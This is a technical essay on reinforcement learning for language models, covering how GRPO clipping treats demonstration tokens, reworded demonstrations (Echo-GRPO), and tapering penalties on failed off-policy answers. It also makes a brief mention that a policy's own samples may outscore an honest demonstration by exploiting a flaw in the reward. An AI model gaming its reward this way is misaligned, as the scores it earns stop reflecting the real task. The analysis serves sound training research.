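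With an advantage of −1 the sides swap. At a ratio of 0.5 the minimum is the constant −0.8, and the gradient disappears. At 1.5 the minimum is −1.5, and the gradient survives. The mask $M$ in GRPO's update is therefore

$$M=\begin{cases}0 & A>0 \text{ and } \rho>1+\varepsilon\\ 0 & A<0 \text{ and } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The clipping mask depends on the sign of the advantage but not its size, so clipping doesn't shrink large advantages. If a demonstration is the only success in a group of eight, its advantage is 2.65, and that full value multiplies the gradient of every token that isn't clipped. Clipping also doesn't limit large ratios when the advantage is negative, so a token with a ratio of 5 keeps its gradient at five times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

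Clipping does limit how far repeated updates on one batch can move a token's probability in the direction its advantage favors. This limit is loose, because one large step can move the probability well past it, and the mask blocks only later pushes.

### Why the denominator matters

Let $p$ be the token's current probability, $p_{\text{old}}$ its probability under the model just before the batch's updates, and $D$ its probability under the demonstrator. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a demonstrated token loses its gradient under these conditions:

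| Denominator | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own earlier probability | $p>1.2\,p_{\text{old}}$ | $p<0.8\,p_{\text{old}}$ |
| Demonstrator's true probability | $p>1.2\,D$ | $p<0.8\,D$ |
| Constant 1 | never | $p<0.8$ |
| No ratio | never | never |

When the ratio's denominator is the model's own earlier probability, every ratio is 1 on the first update, so the mask removes nothing. On later updates from the same batch, the mask removes a token's gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%. A token that starts at 0.001 loses its gradient above 0.0012, and one that starts at 0.5 loses it above 0.6. A token that starts above 0.833 never loses its gradient this way, because its probability cannot exceed 1. If every batch raised the probability exactly to the limit, a token that starts at 0.001 would need 35 batches to reach 0.5.

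Using the demonstrator's true probability in the ratio gives the opposite pattern. A token that is far less likely under the policy than under the demonstrator has a ratio near zero. The token keeps this tiny weight if the demonstration succeeded, but the mask excludes it from the first update onward if the demonstration failed.

Setting the denominator to 1 has a similar effect. No ratio can exceed 1, so clipping never removes tokens from successful demonstrations. In failed demonstrations, it removes every token to which the policy assigns a probability below 0.8.

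Rare tokens also tend to reach the limit sooner when the denominator is the model's own earlier probability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (June 2026) derives that, for a token with probability $p$, a small random change in the logits gives the ratio a standard deviation proportional to $1-p$. On 54,173 tokens, the measured variance scaled as $(1-p)^{1.90}$, close to the predicted $(1-p)^2$.

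By this formula, the ratios of a token with probability 0.9 are about a tenth as spread out as those of a rare token. The spread is nearly the same for tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.001, since $1-p$ is 0.9 for one and 0.999 for the other. The formula therefore separates tokens the model is sure of from the rest, but it does not single out very rare tokens.

In the same analysis, clipped tokens clustered where both the token's probability and the entropy were low. In these places, the model gave a high probability to one word, but the text contained another. Such tokens are rare in a model's own samples, but a demonstration from a model with a different vocabulary can contain many.

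### Echo-GRPO

The most detailed study of clipped demonstrations is *Reason in the Words You Speak* (August 2026), in which Lee, Park and colleagues trained models to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. Each group had six answers, one of them a demonstration from a larger model, Seed1.5-VL. The ratios used the trained model's own earlier probability in the denominator.

In one example from Lee and colleagues, clipping removed the word "robot" from a demonstration whose correct answer was that a robot's identity had been revealed. Over the whole run, meaningful words, such as nouns from the question and the answer options, made up 71.8% of clipped tokens. The researchers conclude that training rewarded the right answer and left out the reasoning behind it.

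The 71.8% is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the share of such words among all tokens. When the demonstrations were reworded to suit the model, the figure was still 67.5%. Rewording had a much larger effect on how much the clip removed than on the kind of word removed.

A more direct test turned off clipping for some tokens and changed nothing else. The scores are averages over three video benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-4B. The first two rows give the comparison without demonstrations.

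| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| GRPO without demonstrations | 56.0 |
| Mixed-Policy GRPO, normal clipping | 35.9 |
| All tokens unclipped | 40.8 |
| Random subset unclipped | 48.4 |
| Meaningful tokens unclipped | 52.0 |
| Reworded demonstrations (Echo-GRPO) | 58.2 |

Unclipping the random subset gained 12.5 points. Unclipping the meaningful subset gained 3.6 points more, and because both subsets had the same number of tokens, that difference is the effect of choosing tokens by meaning. Most of the improvement therefore came from unclipping part of the text, regardless of what that part contained.

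Echo-GRPO, the method the paper proposes, keeps the clip and rewrites the demonstration. Before training starts, the model itself produces the new version token by token, using the product of two of its own distributions:

$$\pi_{\text{rewrite}}(y_t)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y_t\mid \text{question},\,y_{<t})\ \cdot\ \pi_0(y_t\mid \text{question, demonstration},\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and the second factor keeps only its five most likely tokens. It keeps the text faithful to the demonstration's meaning, while the first factor favors words the model would have used anyway. For example, the demonstrator's "school of fish" becomes "several fish".

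Increasing the number of candidates from one to ten lowered the average from 57.0 to 53.4. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the text drifting from the demonstration's meaning.

### Why the ratios exceed the limit

Lee and colleagues attribute the clipping to the distance between the two models. They argue that because demonstrations have positive advantages and their tokens are improbable under the policy, the ratios tend to exceed $1+\varepsilon$.

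That does not follow from the paper's own objective, under which every token starts at a ratio of 1, however improbable it is. If the demonstrator's probability were in the denominator, improbable tokens would have ratios far below the upper limit. In either case, an improbable token's ratio can exceed the limit only if something raises the token's probability after sampling.

Earlier updates on the same batch move the ratios of demonstration tokens. Lee and colleagues split each batch of 16 into minibatches of 4, which gives four updates in one pass. The first update cannot clip anything because the policy has not changed yet. If training went through each batch only once, the demonstrations in the second minibatch had not yet been trained on when the mask was applied to them. Their ratios had moved because updates on other prompts had changed the shared parameters. Demonstrations from one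 source use similar wording, so training on one would raise the probability of many tokens in the rest.

The paper's larger run, which used about 9,000 training examples instead of 2,400, supports this interpretation. The figures show the share of training samples with at least one clipped token.

| Steps | Mixed-Policy GRPO | GRPO | Echo-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 100–200 | 9.0% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
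| 200–300 | 21.5% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| 300–400 | 44.6% | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| 400–500 | 42.1% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| after 500 | 28.2% | 5.7% | 5.5% |

There is almost no gap for the first 200 steps, which suggests that unfamiliar wording alone does not trigger the clip. If it did, the gap should be widest at the start, before the model has learned anything from the demonstrations. Clipping rises later, when the policy has presumably begun to change quickly, so unstable training probably causes some of the clipping, rather than the reverse.

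### Why unclipping everything was worse than unclipping some

Unclipping every token scored 11.2 points lower than unclipping only the meaningful tokens, even though it restores those tokens too. This suggests that lost signal is not the whole problem. Lee and colleagues do not explain the lower score.

The most likely explanation is that the clip was also limiting runaway updates. GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of its current probability to its earlier one. Without the clip, a token with a positive advantage keeps getting a stronger push as its probability rises past the limit, so at ten times its earlier probability it gets ten times the weight. When the advantage is negative, the weight shrinks as the token's probability falls, so removing the clip does less damage.

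Unclipping a subset of tokens restores some of the signal while the rest stay clipped. Because the tokens share parameters, clipping the rest also restrains the unclipped ones. On this view, the best share of tokens to unclip is somewhere between none and all. The paper tests only three shares, which is too few to locate the best one, and it does not report repeated runs, so the exact gaps between the results may not be reliable.

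Training on more data raised the score by almost the same amount as unclipping the meaningful tokens. In the larger run, plain Mixed-Policy GRPO scored 51.7 on the same three benchmarks with its clip in place, 15.8 points above the smaller run. It still scored below GRPO without demonstrations, which reached 56.4.

### How much rewording gains

The main comparison covers three models and averages five video benchmarks.

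| Training | InternVL3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| GRPO | 50.9 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| Mixed-Policy GRPO | 48.5 | 39.5 | 53.6 |
| LUFFY | – | 51.9 | – |
| Echo-GRPO | 52.7 | 57.2 | 58.2 |

Plain Mixed-Policy GRPO did worse than GRPO on all three models, and on one of them it did worse than no training. LUFFY, which never clips demonstrated tokens, avoided the collapse but scored four points below GRPO. Echo-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.8 and 1.3 points on the smaller models and tied with it on the largest. The 22.3-point gain in the unclipping experiment is relative to a method that had failed, and the benefit over training without demonstrations is modest.

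A test on text showed a bigger difference. After training on 5,000 reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 41.1% on three mathematics competitions when trained with Echo-GRPO, 33.3% with GRPO and 31.1% with Mixed-Policy GRPO. If each competition has 30 problems, which fits the percentages, these scores correspond to 37, 30 and 28 correct answers out of 90.

Rewording demonstrations also helps in methods that don't clip them. When Lee and colleagues used reworded demonstrations for imitation before GRPO, the five-benchmark average rose from 54.0 to 57.8. With a separate imitation loss alongside reinforcement learning, it rose from 50.4 to 53.0. The gain was only 0.3 in LUFFY, which also doesn't clip demonstrations.

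The new wording also does not have to come from the trained model. When a different small model, InternVL3.5-4B, paraphrased the demonstrations, the three-benchmark average rose from 35.9 to 52.7. The average was 56.9 when the trained model did the paraphrasing, and 58.2 with the two-distribution method. A paraphrase that made no attempt to match the trained model's style therefore produced about three quarters of the two-distribution method's gain. The original demonstrations may have been hard for small models to learn from, partly because of clipping and partly for other reasons.

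The two-distribution method gains the last 1.3 points but takes 163.9 milliseconds per token, compared with 9.4 for the simple paraphrase. A developer needs to run it only once, before training.

### Clipping as a brake

The evidence for keeping the clip comes from training a model on its own stale samples. Yao and colleagues tested whether GRPO's stability came from the importance ratio or the clip by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems, using answers from older versions of the policy.

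The plain update, with neither ratio nor clip, collapsed in these runs, while GRPO was stable. A third version kept the clip but stopped using the ratio as a weight, and its results were nearly identical to GRPO's. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.2-3B on a tool-use task. In GSPO, which clips whole answers, removing the ratio as a weight also made little difference.

The weight matters so little in these runs because most ratios that survive clipping lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The finding does not carry over to a demonstration whose ratio has 1 or the demonstrator's probability as its denominator. That ratio can be 0.001, so the weight almost entirely determines how much the demonstration contributes to the update.

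The shape of the mask also affects training. Yao and colleagues tried a two-sided mask, which drops a token's gradient whenever its ratio is outside the range, even when the update would bring the ratio back. Training improved quickly at first and then tended to collapse. A "ring" mask, which restored the corrective gradients for tokens with ratios below 0.4 or above 3, balanced speed and stability better.

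A two-sided mask would be especially harmful to demonstrations whose importance ratio has a denominator of 1. It would drop every token to which the policy gives a probability below 0.8, leaving only tokens the policy was already likely to produce.

In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, removing the clip from off-policy GRPO made the gradient about 200 times as large. It also turned the gradient's main directions by an average of 50.7 degrees, measured layer by layer.

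Clipping limits the size of the update by discarding tokens, but it mostly discards improbable ones, which matter a great deal to the update's direction. The clipped gradient was about the same size as the on-policy gradient, but its main directions were 47.4 degrees away from those of the on-policy gradient. Taken alone, tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient four times as large as the full gradient, and better aligned with it than the gradient from tokens with a probability above 0.8.

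Which tokens contribute most therefore depends on the number of updates per batch. Improbable tokens contribute most when there are few updates, but with many updates, the clip removes so many improbable tokens that probable ones contribute more. The paper uses this to explain why some researchers, who made 2 updates per batch, succeeded by holding back improbable tokens, while others, who made 16, succeeded by concentrating on uncertain ones.

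The formula behind this explanation assumes that a token's advantage is proportional to how far its log-ratio has moved. This assumption fits successful demonstrations poorly, because every token in a successful demonstration has the same positive advantage, so the measured pattern is better evidence than the formula.

### When clipping makes no difference

*Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, March 2026) concludes the opposite, that mathematical training does not need clipping. Their method, RGRA, keeps the group-relative advantage but removes the ratio and the clip. They trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,800 grade-school problems and compared RGRA with GRPO on nine benchmarks. RGRA outperformed GRPO in 17 of the 27 comparisons.

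RGRA won 17 of the 27 comparisons with GRPO, lost nine and tied one. Even if the comparisons were independent, a fair coin would give a result at least this lopsided about one time in six. The experiment is decent evidence that RGRA is no worse than GRPO under these conditions, but weak evidence that it is better.

The conditions explain most of the disagreement with Yao and colleagues. RGRA's objective uses answers from the current policy. If training makes only one update per batch of fresh answers, every ratio is 1, so the mask removes nothing and GRPO and RGRA make the same update. Carrino and colleagues do not report how many updates they made per batch. They also kept a small KL penalty and trained only a low-rank add-on to the model's weights, both of which also restrain the policy.

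The collapses all occurred in runs where the policy had moved away from the one that generated the answers. Yao and colleagues deliberately created this gap by using stale data. *MOER* reported a collapse when training with LUFFY's unclipped objective took four gradient steps per batch. So clipping is unnecessary when the probability ratios between the two policies stay near 1, but becomes necessary as they move further from 1.

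Demonstrations complicate this rule because the denominator of the probability ratio can hide how unlikely they are under the policy. If the denominator is the model's own earlier probability and each batch gets only one update, the ratio is 1 and no demonstration is clipped, however unlikely it is. A clipping rate of zero in such a run means only that the model hasn't changed since sampling.

### Wider and softer limits

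The easiest compromise between the standard clip and no clip is to raise the upper limit. The table shows how far this lets a token's probability rise from 0.001 when the denominator is the model's own earlier probability, assuming that the token appears in every batch and stops exactly at the limit.

| Rule | Upper limit on the ratio | Probability after one batch | Batches to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
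| PPO and GRPO | 1.2 | 0.0012 | 35 |
| DAPO | 1.28 | 0.00128 | 26 |
| ACPO, rare tokens | about 1.4 | 0.0014 | 19 |
| Yao and colleagues' wide range | 3 | 0.003 | 6 |

In practice, a demonstration might appear only once per pass through the data, so these counts are most useful for comparing the rules.

Yao and colleagues found that the wide range, with limits of 0.4 and 3, sped up learning without making it unstable in nearly all their settings. Raising the learning rate under the standard clip did not match this improvement. The wide range traded stability for speed only in a run where every answer came from the initial policy and the data never changed. A fixed pool of demonstrations is closer to that run than to the other settings, so a wide limit is riskier for demonstrations than the main result suggests.

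ACPO, the method from the June analysis, sorts tokens into five groups by probability and gives each group its own clipping limit. The limit is 0.2 plus three times the standard deviation of the group's ratios. With the standard deviations measured in the paper, the limit is about 0.4 for improbable tokens and 0.22 for probable ones. However, all tokens with a probability below 0.2 share a group, so a demonstrated token at 0.001 has the same limit as an ordinary one at 0.15.

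CISPO softens the rule differently, by capping the ratio used as a weight without ever removing a token's gradient. Every token of a demonstration can therefore still contribute to the update. Much of the instability remains, since the gradient in the June measurements was still 33 times as large as with the standard clip.

The same paper trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, to compare the rules.

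| Method | 2 updates per batch | 16 updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| CISPO | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| ACPO | 75.7 | 76.3 |

CISPO matched the other rules with two updates per batch, but its score fell 19 points with sixteen updates. On six mathematics benchmarks its score fell much less, from 37.9 to 35.5, which was about the same as DAPO's drop. All these runs used the model's own samples, and nobody appears to have compared the rules on groups that contain demonstrations.

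### Clipping under random rewards

Clipping might also amplify a model's habits when the reward is unrelated to them. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that a Qwen mathematics model improved substantially when trained with random rewards. They attributed the gain to clipping, which they argued strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This model already tended to reason in code, which happened to work well.

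The mask could explain this. Random rewards are unrelated to the answers, so without a clip the positive and negative pushes on each token cancel on average. With a clip, a token whose probability has risen above the upper limit keeps only the negative pushes, which pull it back down. The reverse happens below the lower limit.

A rare token's probability ratio can cross either clipping limit. A token whose probability starts above 0.833 can cross only the lower limit, so clipping can bias its probability upward but never downward. This imbalance favors tokens that are already likely. It arises only when each batch is used for several updates, because the ratios must change before clipping can act.

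Two replies later in 2025 disputed how much this explains. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the Qwen models had seen many of the test problems before, and found that only accurate rewards gave steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. Chen, Li and colleagues calculated in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model much, and argued that clipping mainly makes its output less varied. The mask is imbalanced, but we can infer little about the size of the imbalance from its existence, and a gain on one family of models is weak evidence that clipping alone improves reasoning.

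The same imbalance affects successful demonstrations when the denominator is the model's own earlier probability. Words that were unlikely under the model can reach the upper limit within a few updates, while words that were already likely never reach it. With several updates per batch, clipping therefore shifts what the model learns from a demonstration toward the parts it was already likely to produce.

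## Demonstrations that score below the group average

A demonstration can fail because a weaker model wrote it, it exceeds the length limit, or the checker cannot parse its final line. An honest demonstration can also score lower than the policy's own samples when those samples exploit a flaw in the reward. In each case, if any of the policy's samples scores higher, the demonstration's advantage is negative and training makes the policy less likely to produce it.

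### How the push grows

If $k$ of the policy's seven own samples succeed and the demonstration fails, the group has $k$ successes and $8-k$ failures. The demonstration's advantage is then $-\sqrt{k/(8-k)}$, or $-k/8$ if it is not divided by the standard deviation.

| $k$ | Failing demonstration | Each own success | Failing demonstration, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.25 |
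| 4 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −1.73 | 0.58 | −0.75 |
| 7 | −2.65 | 0.38 | −0.875 |

As the policy improves, successful demonstrations influence training less and failing ones influence it more. A failing demonstration has the most influence on prompts the policy always solves. Eight samples from the policy would all succeed on such a prompt and produce no gradient, but including one failing demonstration makes the prompt produce updates again.

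With graded rewards, even a good demonstration can have a negative advantage. If the policy's own seven samples each score 0.95 and the demonstration scores 0.90, the demonstration's advantage is −2.65, or −0.044 without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Why the push does not stop by itself

Raising an answer's log-probability has a natural end, since the log-probability cannot exceed zero. Lowering it has none. Le Roux and colleagues write out the objective that plain REINFORCE maximizes on a fixed dataset with rewards of 1 and −1:

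$$\sum_{y\ \text{good}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{bad}}\mu(y)\log\pi(y)$$

Here $\mu$ is the data distribution. The second sum can grow without bound, because the optimizer can always increase it by making a single bad answer even less likely.

The same problem barely arises on-policy, because a policy that rarely gives an answer rarely samples it. Suppose a bad answer starts at a probability of 1%, and each penalty lowers its log-probability by 0.1. If training can penalize the answer only when the policy samples it, its probability is about 0.5% after 1,000 updates. It falls to about $4\times10^{-46}$ if a demonstration supplies the answer at every update. Almost all of that decline is useless, because the policy had stopped giving the answer long before.

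### Where the removed probability goes

When training lowers a demonstration's probability, the other answers gain that probability, because probabilities sum to 1. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, under a softmax, reducing the probability of an error raises the logit of each alternative $k$ in proportion to $\pi(\text{error})\,\pi(k)$, so the likeliest alternative's logit rises most. That formula uses the gradient of the probability. A policy gradient on a demonstration uses the gradient of the log-probability, which removes the factor $\pi(\text{error})$, so the push on the alternatives does not shrink as the error becomes rarer.

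Suppose a policy solves a problem by three correct methods, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 9.9%, and gives the demonstrated wrong answer 0.1% of the time. One update with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 1 has this effect:

| Answer | Before | After one update | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 68% | 97% |
| Method B | 30% | 25% | 2.6% |
| Method C | 9.9% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
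| Wrong answer | 0.1% | 0.02% | almost 0 |

The wrong answer's probability could fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet method A gained eight points in one update, nearly all of them from the other two correct methods. Researchers call this the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits the analysis to Ren and Sutherland, who found the effect even in simple logistic regression. The paper also reproduces it for penalties on answers in the low-probability "valleys" of a distribution.

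*SPS* (2026) derives squeezing from normalization alone, lowering only the penalized token's logit. But that would raise all the other probabilities by the same factor, leaving their proportions unchanged. Probability concentrates on the top token because the gradient also raises the other logits and favors the largest. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that it does so because raising the largest logit is the most efficient way to shrink all the other probabilities.

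Squeezing should make a policy too confident in its most likely answer, but actual collapses often look different. Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026), in *F-TIS*, trained models on each other's answers and report that penalizing unlikely answers from other models often ended in gibberish. In Le Roux and colleagues' experiments, most of the collapsed model's output was also unusable.

One likely reason is that the softmax argument covers only a single context. A language model has a separate distribution after every token, and a failing demonstration changes the distributions along its own text, which the policy would seldom write. Ordinary answers change only through shared parameters, and the softmax formula doesn't determine the direction of that change. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* makes the general point that a badly placed negative gradient can affect the model's confidence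 in other responses.

### Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE

The method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, TOPR, treats good and bad answers differently. Its update is

$$\sum_{R(y)\ge0}\mu(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\sum_{R(y)<0}\mu(y)\,\min\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\Big)R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Good answers get full imitation weight, however unlikely they are under the current policy, while bad answers are weighted by the importance ratio of the whole answer, capped at 1. Once the policy is a thousand times less likely than the data source to give a bad answer, the penalty shrinks to a thousandth of its full size. Sampling from the policy would have limited the penalty in the same way, because the policy would rarely produce that answer.

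| Method | Weight on a good answer | Weight on a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good answers | 1 | 0 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated importance sampling | ratio, at most 1 | ratio, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | ratio, at most 1 |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective is bounded if and only if the weight on bad answers can fall to zero. A fixed penalty, however small, therefore fails if training on the same data goes on long enough.

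The TOPR experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 16 sampled solutions for each of 7,473 grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 32 for each of 7,500 competition problems (MATH). Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed. PPO made little progress because clipping soon removed most of the data. TOPR kept improving and almost doubled the model's first-try accuracy on MATH. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but clearly worse than TOPR.

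The share of good answers mattered a great deal. With a baseline $c$ and rewards of 1 and −1, a good answer has weight $1-c$ and a bad one $1+c$, so a dataset in which a fraction $p$ is good behaves as if the fraction were

$$\tilde p=\frac{p\,(1-c)}{1+(1-2p)\,c}$$

Accuracy peaked when this effective share was around 10–20%, whether 10% or 50% of the data were actually good. For the half-good dataset, a baseline of 0.7 gives a share of 15%. Reaching that share means raising the baseline, while asymmetric REINFORCE lowers it. The two recommendations are compatible because asymmetric REINFORCE has no taper and has to protect the model from bad answers another way.

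In a related test, the researchers kept only the first correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. Early in training on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce, this method helped less.

Capping the ratio made little difference under the default settings. It mattered when 60% of the data were bad and the researchers loosened the limit on gradient size. Under those conditions, uncapped importance sampling raised the model's share of bad reasoning from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved the model.

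These reasoning experiments used samples that the model itself generated before each round of training. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties with data from another source. If $\mu$ is the demonstrator's true distribution, the ratio for a long demonstration is practically zero from the start, so TOPR would ignore nearly every failure. A developer could instead use the policy's own earlier probability as $\mu$. The weight would then start at 1 and fall quickly on a long answer, so the demonstration would affect training only briefly, which seems close to what a developer would want.

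### Near and remote failures

In *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when training reuses the same bad answers many times. They measure an answer's remoteness by $-\log\pi(y)$, its surprise under the current policy. They prove that each negative update makes the answer more remote and never weakens the gradient of the next one. For continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, the gradient grows without limit. For tokens, as in language models, the gradient still persists but levels off, because the push on a token's logit cannot exceed the size of the advantage.

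Whether training converges depends on $\rho$, the total weight of negative updates divided by that of positive ones. Below 1, a stable end point can exist, and the negative updates move it away from the bad answers. At 1, the policy generally keeps drifting, and above 1, no stable end point exists. Group-relative advantages sum to zero, so $\rho$ is exactly 1 on a fixed dataset. In mixed training, fresh samples from the policy ease this problem because their advantages change as the policy does.

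The displacement can also shrink the less common of two good methods, even when the negative data contain neither. Suppose the positive data split 80 to 20 between two good methods, and the negative data contain only a third, useless one. For a softmax policy trained on fixed data, the update leads to a split of 90 to 10 at $\rho=0.25$, and the second method disappears at $\rho=0.4$.

To find out which failures cause collapse, Huo and colleagues built an artificial task with continuous actions, where they could vary how remote an answer was while holding its advantage fixed. Removing or capping the remote failures eliminated collapse, as did scaling down all negative updates. Removing the nearby failures hardly changed how often training collapsed. These results are good evidence about the cause of collapse, but the experiment is much weaker evidence that failures are useful in general. Moderate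 negative weight did raise reward above what positive examples alone achieved, but the researchers had placed the best action beyond the positive examples, in the direction the nearby failures pushed.

Their method, DRPO, leaves nearby failures alone and tapers the remote ones. For tokens the weight is

$$\min\big\{1,\ (e^{\tau}\pi)^{\lambda/c}\big\}$$

where $\tau$ sets the threshold and $\lambda/c$ the steepness. With a threshold at a probability of 1% and a steepness of 1, an answer at 0.1% gets a tenth of the penalty. Repeated penalties then reduce its probability along a power law instead of exponentially. TOPR is the special case with a steepness of 1 and a threshold at the data source's own probability.

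The language-model test is unusually relevant to demonstrations because a separate generator, rather than the model being trained, produced both the correct and the incorrect answers. These formed a fixed bank for Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an arithmetic expression with a given value. The trained model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the scores measure how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

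| Treatment of failures | Success within 8 attempts |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 14.0% |
| All scaled down equally | 14.2% |
| Gentle taper (reciprocal-linear) | 13.6% |
| Steeper taper (reciprocal-quadratic) | 14.5% |
| Exponential taper (DRPO) | 15.7% |

Keeping foreign failures gained at most 1.7 points over dropping them, and one way of keeping them did worse. Each figure comes from the best setting in a search with two random seeds, so differences of half a point mean little. In a separate comparison, asymmetric REINFORCE and a variant of TOPR both reached 14.4%. On nine simulated robotics tasks, DRPO's total of 698.8 was nearly the same as the 698.5 published for an older method, CQL.

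### Mismatched scales

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, explain the same collapse differently. They consider training that runs generation and updates in parallel, so that answers are somewhat out of date, and that uses no importance ratios. Let $S_i$ be the average of $-\log\pi$ over the tokens of answer $i$. The loss is

$$\frac1G\sum_i A_i\,S_i$$

Although the advantages sum to zero, the terms of the loss may not. A stale failure to which the current policy assigns very low probability has a large $S_i$, so the negative terms can far outweigh the positive ones. ASymPO balances the two exactly by dividing each answer's term by its own current $S_i$, which the optimizer treats as a constant.

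But as a token becomes less likely, its loss grows much faster than the gradient on its logit. A token with a probability of one in a million has six times the loss of a token at one in ten, but the gradient on its logit is only about 11% larger. Liu and colleagues prove an imbalance in the loss value, and it is less clear that this imbalance drives the collapse. Their method has a simpler effect on the gradient, giving less weight to answers that are unlikely under the policy.

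The experiments also tested SPO, a cruder rule that multiplies every negative advantage by 0.2. All runs used 4,000 competition problems and eight answers per problem. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| GRPO | 37.5 | 30.8 | 45.5 |
| SPO | 36.4 | 29.6 | 45.5 |
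| ASymPO | 37.0 | 31.7 | 45.1 |

SPO's stability is expected from the analysis by Huo and colleagues, since multiplying the negative side by 0.2 lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.2. The adaptive rule adds little beyond that, at least on these averages.

SPO's cruder rule may even be preferable for demonstrations, because it leaves successful ones at full weight. Suppose a demonstration has an average token loss of 2.5 and the policy's own samples have an average of 0.5. ASymPO gives the demonstration one-fifth the weight of those samples. This helps if the demonstration fails, but if it succeeds, training under-reinforces the unfamiliar solution the developer wanted to teach. Liu and colleagues tested only out-of-date samples from the model itself, and they caution that current probabilities may not be enough when the source differs greatly from the policy.

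### Dropping failures or keeping them

The simplest protection is to leave failures out of training. Yao and colleagues show that their pairwise derivation permits this, provided the baseline is the mean reward of the remaining answers. They cite the developers of Kimi-Researcher, who discard some negative samples to avoid entropy collapse. In Yao and colleagues' runs on grade-school problems, dropping excess failures worked about as well as clipping with a wide range.

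When a group includes a demonstration, the advantages depend on whether the developer removes it before or after computing them. Suppose six of the policy's own samples succeed, one fails, and the demonstration also fails. If the developer removes the demonstration before computing advantages, the policy's failed sample gets −2.45. If the developer removes it afterwards, that sample gets −1.73, and the remaining positive advantages outweigh the negative one.

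The evidence against dropping below-average samples comes mostly from the policy's own failures. When Carrino and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero in GRPO, their 0.5-billion-parameter model collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps. It averaged 17.0% on five English mathematics benchmarks, compared with 25.6% for full GRPO. Larger models lost less. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.7% compared with 37.3% for full GRPO, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 19.8% compared with 20.1%. Together with the TOPR results, this is a strong reason to keep penalizing mistakes the policy actually makes, but it is little evidence about mistakes that only a demonstrator makes.

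Blagoev and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion- and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model together on grade-school problems, each learning partly from the other's answers. Without any correction, both did much worse than when trained alone. The researchers then dropped answers that had a negative advantage and also diverged from the policy beyond a set threshold. This filter alone prevented collapse and brought both models close to their results from training alone. The smaller model did best with a strict filter, especially early on, but the larger one did better with a looser filter, which suggests that some of the smaller model's failed answers were useful to it.

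Each of those groups contained answers from only one model. When the researchers mixed both models' answers within a group, as Mixed-Policy GRPO does with demonstrations, performance fell noticeably, mainly for the larger model.

Distance filters commonly average the logarithms of an answer's token ratios, but they can underestimate the distance because tokens that became likelier offset others that became less likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, average the absolute values of the logarithms instead, which improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to 3.1 percentage points.

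A developer can also keep the failure and penalize only part of it. A failed solution usually contains many correct steps, and *TTPO* (2026) notes that in ordinary GRPO, positive updates from successful answers offset the penalties on these steps. *TTPO* removes that offset by design, so it penalizes only half of the tokens, those that are most surprising where the model was confident. This is reasonable for the model's own failures, but in a demonstration, those tokens are often just the demonstrator's different wording, so the method would penalize style.

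### Avoidance, no effect and damage

For a softmax over whole answers, one can calculate what pushing down a failing demonstration $d$ does to the policy's expected reward $J$. To first order, the change is proportional to

$$\pi(d)\,\big(J-r(d)\big)+\sum_y\pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-J\big)$$

The first term measures the benefit of avoiding the demonstrated mistake. If the policy makes that mistake in 30% of its answers and succeeds in the other 70%, the term is 0.21. If it makes the mistake in one of every 10,000 answers and still succeeds in 70%, the term is 0.00007. A failing demonstration therefore helps when the policy already makes similar mistakes, and those would usually have appeared in the policy's own samples anyway.

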